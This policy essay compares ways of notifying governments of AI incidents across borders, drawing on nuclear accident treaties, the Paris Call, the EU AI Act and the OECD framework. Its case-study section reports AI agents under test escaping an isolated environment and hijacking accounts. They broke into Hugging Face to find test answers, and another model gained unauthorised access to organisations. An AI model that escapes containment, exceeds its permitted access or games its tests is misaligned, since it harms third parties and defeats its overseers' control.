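A country outside the planned US–China channel could receive notices of AI incidents in three ways. It could accede to a US–China agreement on the channel, if the two countries ever write one. It could sign parallel bilateral agreements with the countries whose accidents worry it. Or it could join a shared body that collects notices from its members and passes them on. France, Britain, India and Pakistan chose bilateral agreements for nuclear weapon accidents, and no country has acceded to any of the four agreements on such accidents. For accidents at civil nuclear plants, governments assigned notification to a shared body in 1986.

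### Joining a US–China agreement

If Japan joined, the US State Department would send the same message to Beijing and Tokyo when an American company lost control of a dangerous model. If the company was Japanese, Tokyo would have to warn Washington and Beijing. Sending a message to one more address takes almost no extra work, so the channel could easily grow.

The United States and China would have set the notification threshold before Japan joined. The United States has proposed covering incidents that threaten national security, which in a two-party agreement would probably mean the security of those two countries. An incident that endangered only Japan might not count unless both agreed to change the wording. Without years of negotiation, Japan would get warnings from the two countries that lead in advanced AI, but it would have to report its own failures to China, a military rival.

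The only direct nuclear precedent is discouraging, because the United States refused in 1972 to let other countries join the 1971 agreement. It refused partly because it feared isolating China, which would not be a concern with an agreement that China had helped to write. But it also wanted to keep control of the text, and that reason would still apply. China would have its own objection, because several likely applicants, such as Japan, Britain and France, are American allies, and it could expect them to side with Washington in any argument about what counts as an incident. It might ask for Russia or Pakistan to join as well.

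The founders could avoid some of this by including an accession clause from the start, which the 1971 agreement lacked. To protect the founders' control, the clause could entitle later members to every notice but give them no vote on amendments. The founders would still have to agree on who may join. If each can veto applicants, every application will depend on US–China relations, but without a veto both founders may refuse to accept the clause.

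### A separate agreement for each pair

With parallel agreements, each notice goes only from one signatory to the other. Under a French–American agreement, the United States would warn France, but Germany would not be warned unless it had its own agreement with the United States or France passed the warning on. A confidentiality rule like the one India and Pakistan adopted could forbid France from sharing it.

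The main attraction of bilateral agreements is that each pair of countries would set its own threshold for notification. France and the Soviet Union replaced the US–Soviet condition about a risk of war with one about harmful effects, and India and Pakistan added fallout. Two allies with closely connected economies might agree to report any AI attack on a hospital or a bank, while two hostile neighbours might cover only military systems. Each country would also choose which others to notify, so Japan could exchange notices with the United States without notifying China.

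For *n* countries to all exchange notices with one another through bilateral agreements, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements. The nine governments that had signed November's Paris Call on AI safety by the day after its launch, together with the United States and China, would need 55. They would need only 19 if each of the nine signed only with the United States and China, and those two signed with each other. But then no agreement would cover a British model that escaped and attacked Canadian companies.

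The larger problem may be that a government with many agreements would have to work with many definitions of an incident. If an American model caused damage in ten countries, officials in Washington would have to check ten of them. They could send every country the same notice to be safe, or they could delay notice until their lawyers had checked each definition.

The best evidence for this route comes from nuclear history. Three pairs of countries used it after 1971, and it worked for governments that would never have accepted one another as members of the same agreement. But it was slow. France signed nearly five years after the United States, Britain six years after, and India and Pakistan more than 35. The French–Soviet and India–Pakistan agreements also left out the duty to report unexplained objects detected by missile warning systems. Countries copying an AI agreement could similarly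 leave out the equivalent duty, which is to ask about an attack whose origin the victim doesn't know.

### The 1986 convention and its shared body

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until two days later, after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. On 26 September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident at a special session of the General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The session lasted three days, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The treaty needed the consent of only three states to take effect, and it was in force by 27 October.

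The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (reproduced by the Centre for International Law, 1986) applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border. The release must also be one that could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. The convention covers accidents at private companies too, because a government must report accidents involving any "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control".

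A notice then moves in stages:

1. The government responsible must tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected "forthwith". It gives the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. It can contact those countries directly or through the agency.
2. The agency must at once inform all parties to the convention, all its own member states, any other country that may be affected and the relevant international organisations. A country can therefore receive a warning without having joined.
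3. The government responsible promptly sends whatever further details it has, such as the known or assumed cause, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. The agency passes these on to any party or member that asks.
4. The government updates this information at suitable intervals until the emergency ends.

Every party must name a contact point that is staffed at all hours, and the agency keeps the list. The convention gives the agency no power to decide that an accident meets the threshold or to investigate one that a government has failed to report. In this it is no stricter than the three bilateral agreements. It goes further on disputes. After a year of talks, either side can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, though a state may opt out of this when it joins.

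The Early Notification Convention differs most from the bilateral agreements in its membership. OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations. Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan joined in 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, and Uzbekistan used the opt-out on disputes. Neither needed anyone's permission, because a state joins by depositing a document and becomes a party thirty days later. The 132 member states would have needed 8,646 bilateral agreements to reach the same result.

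The convention does not require governments to report accidents with nuclear weapons. It lists the facilities and activities it covers, from reactors to radioactive sources in spacecraft, and weapons are not among them. Governments "may" report other nuclear accidents, and the five recognised nuclear powers each declared that they would do so for accidents with weapons. They include China, which has no weapon accident agreement with any country. China made its declaration unilaterally in 1986, addressed it to no particular rival, and is not bound by the convention to keep it. The list does include any reactor "wherever located", so a fire in the reactor of a missile submarine could require a notice even though damage to its warheads would not.

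The convention's record is mixed. Japan reported to the IAEA during the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, and the agency relayed the information to other governments, but nobody could have hidden that accident. A better test came in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106 but no government reported an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia runs the Mayak reprocessing plant. Russia had belonged to the convention for thirty years, and the IAEA had staff to relay a report, but Russia made none and denied that Mayak was the source. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm anyone, so a government could have argued that the reporting threshold was not met.

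### A shared body for AI

A similar body for AI would receive one notice from the country where the incident began and send it to every member. The members would agree on the threshold for notification in the founding text, and each government would apply it to its own incidents. Each member would need a contact point open day and night and a domestic rule requiring companies to report incidents, and would pay a share of the running costs. When a country reported a failure, all the other members, including its rivals, would learn of it at the same time.

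Small countries would gain most. The United States and China are unlikely to negotiate an AI agreement with Sierra Leone, but its banks run the same software as banks elsewhere. Under the 1986 convention, if a party has no nuclear programme but borders a non-party that does, the IAEA must help it look into setting up radiation monitoring. An AI body could offer small countries similar help in detecting attacks by AI agents.

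None of the four agreements on weapon accidents used an intermediary, so they do not directly support this route and may even count against it. The governments that accepted a shared body for reactors excluded weapons, and they would probably insist on the same exception for military AI. The system would then not cover an error like the one that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese cargo ship in 2026.

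AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA. In 1986 the agency was nearly thirty years old, it had technical staff, and most of the relevant governments were already members, so the convention only had to give it another task. A new AI body would have to hire staff, secure a budget and earn its members' trust before it could relay notifications.

### What already crosses borders

On 9 November 2026 a group of governments, companies and civil society organisations signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Neither list includes the United States or China, although several American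 companies signed, including OpenAI and Hugging Face.

The signatories describe rapid alert systems as "essential". They recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing "timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents" and on early signs of serious harm, which none of the nuclear accident agreements covers. But they commit only to exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The text sets no deadline and names no office to receive an alert. The French safety organisation CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The complaint is fair for incident notices, because a signatory that sent none would break no specific promise.

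The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The duty has applied since August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), and it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. A separate duty covers providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

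An American company therefore has to report directly to a regulator in Brussels, without going through the US government. No nuclear agreement worked this way. But the Act does not require the AI Office to pass reports on to governments outside the EU, so on its own it only gives one large member a way to collect notices.

It is also unclear how serious an incident must be to require notification. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a later security incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, but the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

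The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It lists 29 items that a report could contain and treats seven as mandatory. Governments can use it to make their records comparable, but it does not oblige anyone to send a report to another country. Negotiators following any of the three routes could use it as a starting point for their own report form.

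The last candidate is the group of national institutes that test AI models, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members in 2024 included the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China. These institutes employ people who could understand a technical warning, and the Paris signatories want them to help make test results comparable across countries. Nobody has given the network the task of relaying urgent notices. Its members are used to exchanging test methods, and would need new rules, and probably night shifts, to relay such notices.

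### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to their test. Hugging Face is an American platform, founded by French entrepreneurs, where developers around the world share AI models. The incident shows how each route would work in practice, because a company in one country lost control of its agents and there were possible victims in many countries.

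| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents hijack Hugging Face user accounts and probe the site for weaknesses |
| 4 July | Agents overload an internal OpenAI server; OpenAI fixes the flaw they had exploited and reports it to the software's maker |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's main systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown AI agent |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its agents were responsible |
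| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |

Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) revealed the activity in May. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) compiled most of the other dates from an OpenAI presentation. The date of the break-in comes from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

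No agreement between governments required anyone to tell another country. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's public statement (2026) described contacts with Hugging Face, the software maker and the owners of other services whose accounts its agents had used, but mentioned no government. OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office, as Bastians and Herbosch (2026) point out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

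They argue that the AI Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. The difference may be which models were involved. OpenAI named both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release, and it is doubtful how far the Act applies to models used only inside a company. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. If it does, the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. Counting from 20 July, the report was due by 25 July.

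The table shows what each of the three routes would probably have added, assuming that China, France and Japan took part and that OpenAI told the US government as soon as it knew.

| | Accession to a US–China agreement | Parallel agreements | Shared body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends the notice | The US government, to each member | The US government, under each agreement separately | The US government, once, to the body |
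| Who has to be told | China, France and Japan, if the incident threatens national security as the text defines it | Whichever partners' agreements cover it, perhaps France but not China | Every member, if the incident may cause significant harm abroad |
| Earliest likely date | 20 or 21 July | 20 or 21 July, later where lawyers have to compare texts | 20 or 21 July |
| Likeliest reason for silence | Washington treats an attack on an American company as a domestic matter | The affected country has no agreement | Washington judges the harm abroad too small |

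All three routes would have produced a notice at about the time OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly. For this incident, the choice of route therefore matters less than when the duty to notify begins.

If the duty had covered early signs of harm, as the Paris signatories suggest, it could have applied on 4 July, a week before the break-in. By then OpenAI knew enough to cancel stolen credentials and fix a previously unknown flaw. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them, and a company will not report a sign it does not recognise. A duty that applied this early would also produce a great many notices about incidents that led to no harm.

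The duty to notify could instead have fallen on the victim's government. American authorities knew from 16 July that an AI agent of unknown origin had attacked a company on their territory. Article 3 of the 1971 agreement requires a government to report unidentified objects on its warning systems. Under a similar rule, the United States would have asked China and the other countries whether they could explain the attack. They could not have, but each government, including the American one, could have asked its own AI companies to check. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI, not yet knowing that its own models were the attackers. If the US government had questioned it, OpenAI might have made the connection before 20 July.

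A harm-based threshold could also delay notice, because the harm may not be known at first. Hugging Face first reported access to limited internal datasets and credentials and was still working out the effects on customers. On 27 July it added findings on customer content, and on 30 July it corrected its account of which outside parties had been involved, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Officials who waited to learn whether French or Chinese customers had been harmed would have waited more than a week. The 1986 convention deals with this well because it requires notice when harm abroad is only possible, with details to follow.

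The agents got out by exploiting a flaw in the widely used software package Artifactory that its makers did not know about. Describing that flaw in a first notice to more than a hundred governments would also have been dangerous, because it would have given them all a working method of attack before the makers had fixed it. Radiation data does not pose this risk. An AI body would have to keep technical details out of the general notice and give them only to the maker and to those who needed to protect themselves.

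### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Each of the four agreements on weapon accidents was designed for an accident in one country that would frighten one particular rival. The break-in frightened no rival government, and the organisations that most needed to know were Hugging Face and the owners of four accounts on other services. OpenAI's agents had used one of those accounts to relay traffic and another to store data. An investigator who followed the trail would have reached an innocent company first, and that company could as easily have been in Germany or India. A chain of hijacked accounts is much harder to trace than a radioactive cloud, which monitoring stations can follow back to its source using wind data. The country where an AI incident began may therefore not know that it owes others an explanation.

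An accident could still be mistaken for an attack if it hit a different target. If the same agents had broken into a Chinese electricity company, investigators would have found a skilled attack coming from American servers, and for nine days nobody in the United States could have told them it was an accident. The nuclear agreements rely on a weapon's owner knowing more than anyone else about what has gone wrong with it, but OpenAI did not know more than Hugging Face until 20 July. If the two governments had used a hotline before then, the United States would have issued a denial that it believed but that was wrong.

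In an AI incident, companies also do much of the work that soldiers and diplomats do in a nuclear accident. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to ask for help cancelling credentials that OpenAI's agents had stolen, Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Going through a foreign ministry would not have helped. A government channel would help more where the victim is a foreign state agency, or where the company doesn't know whom it has harmed or has a reason to keep quiet.

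America's allies need AI incident notification much more than they needed a nuclear accident agreement in 1972, when Henry Kissinger could argue that they hardly needed one. An ally has little reason to fear an American attack, but an AI accident can still harm it. American companies sell their models and services throughout Europe, Japan and Canada, so when one of them loses control of a model, people in allied countries are among the most likely victims. Close contact between governments helps only if someone has told the American government about the accident. This may be why the Paris signatories are mostly American allies, and why they asked companies as well as governments to share information.

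The nuclear agreements are still relevant to military AI. In Ruhl's scenario, a malfunctioning weapon in the South China Sea belongs to a state and endangers one rival, so the 1971 text would need little adaptation.

### Starting with two countries or with many

One argument for starting with the United States and China is that they have the most advanced models and large armed forces, and are the pair most likely to mistake an accident for an attack, with terrible results. Another is that a channel between them is the only arrangement made specifically for AI incidents that both governments have publicly agreed to set up. Neither is part of the Paris Call, and the network of institutes and the OECD both include the United States but not China. Two sets of officials can also settle a definition and a form faster than twenty, and they can keep an embarrassing notice secret, which a body with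 a hundred members could not.

Those who would start with many countries can answer that the incidents so far did not arise from a quarrel between superpowers. Companies' models escaped or exceeded their limits in the break-in at Hugging Face, the incident at RubyGems and the unauthorised access to three organisations by an Anthropic model, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covers along with the OpenAI case. The first warnings needed to reach whoever ran the affected computers, in whatever country. The founders of a two-country channel may also come to want to keep it exclusive, as the Americans did within months of signing the 1971 agreement.

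Agreements between two countries are not clearly faster to negotiate than agreements among many. The text of the 1986 convention was ready five months after the Chernobyl disaster, while the United States and China have been discussing AI risks since May 2024 and have not published a definition of an incident. But the 1986 negotiations moved quickly because the disaster made them urgent and an existing agency could act on that urgency. Without a comparable AI disaster, a negotiation among a hundred governments would probably take years and produce wording as loose as the Paris Call's.

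Dividing AI incidents among several routes looks more promising than relying on any one. The 1986 convention expressly allows members to make further arrangements among themselves, and Britain and the Soviet Union did so for civil nuclear accidents. For AI, the United States and China would keep a private channel for incidents that could look like an attack by one on the other, including military ones. The Paris signatories could start a small relay for reports of escaped models and stolen credentials, perhaps staffed by the testing institutes and open to any government that names a contact point.

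The two systems would need the same definitions and the same form. Otherwise, an official dealing with an escaped model would have to work out which system covered the incident before warning anyone. The OECD's list of items is the obvious starting point for both the definitions and the form.
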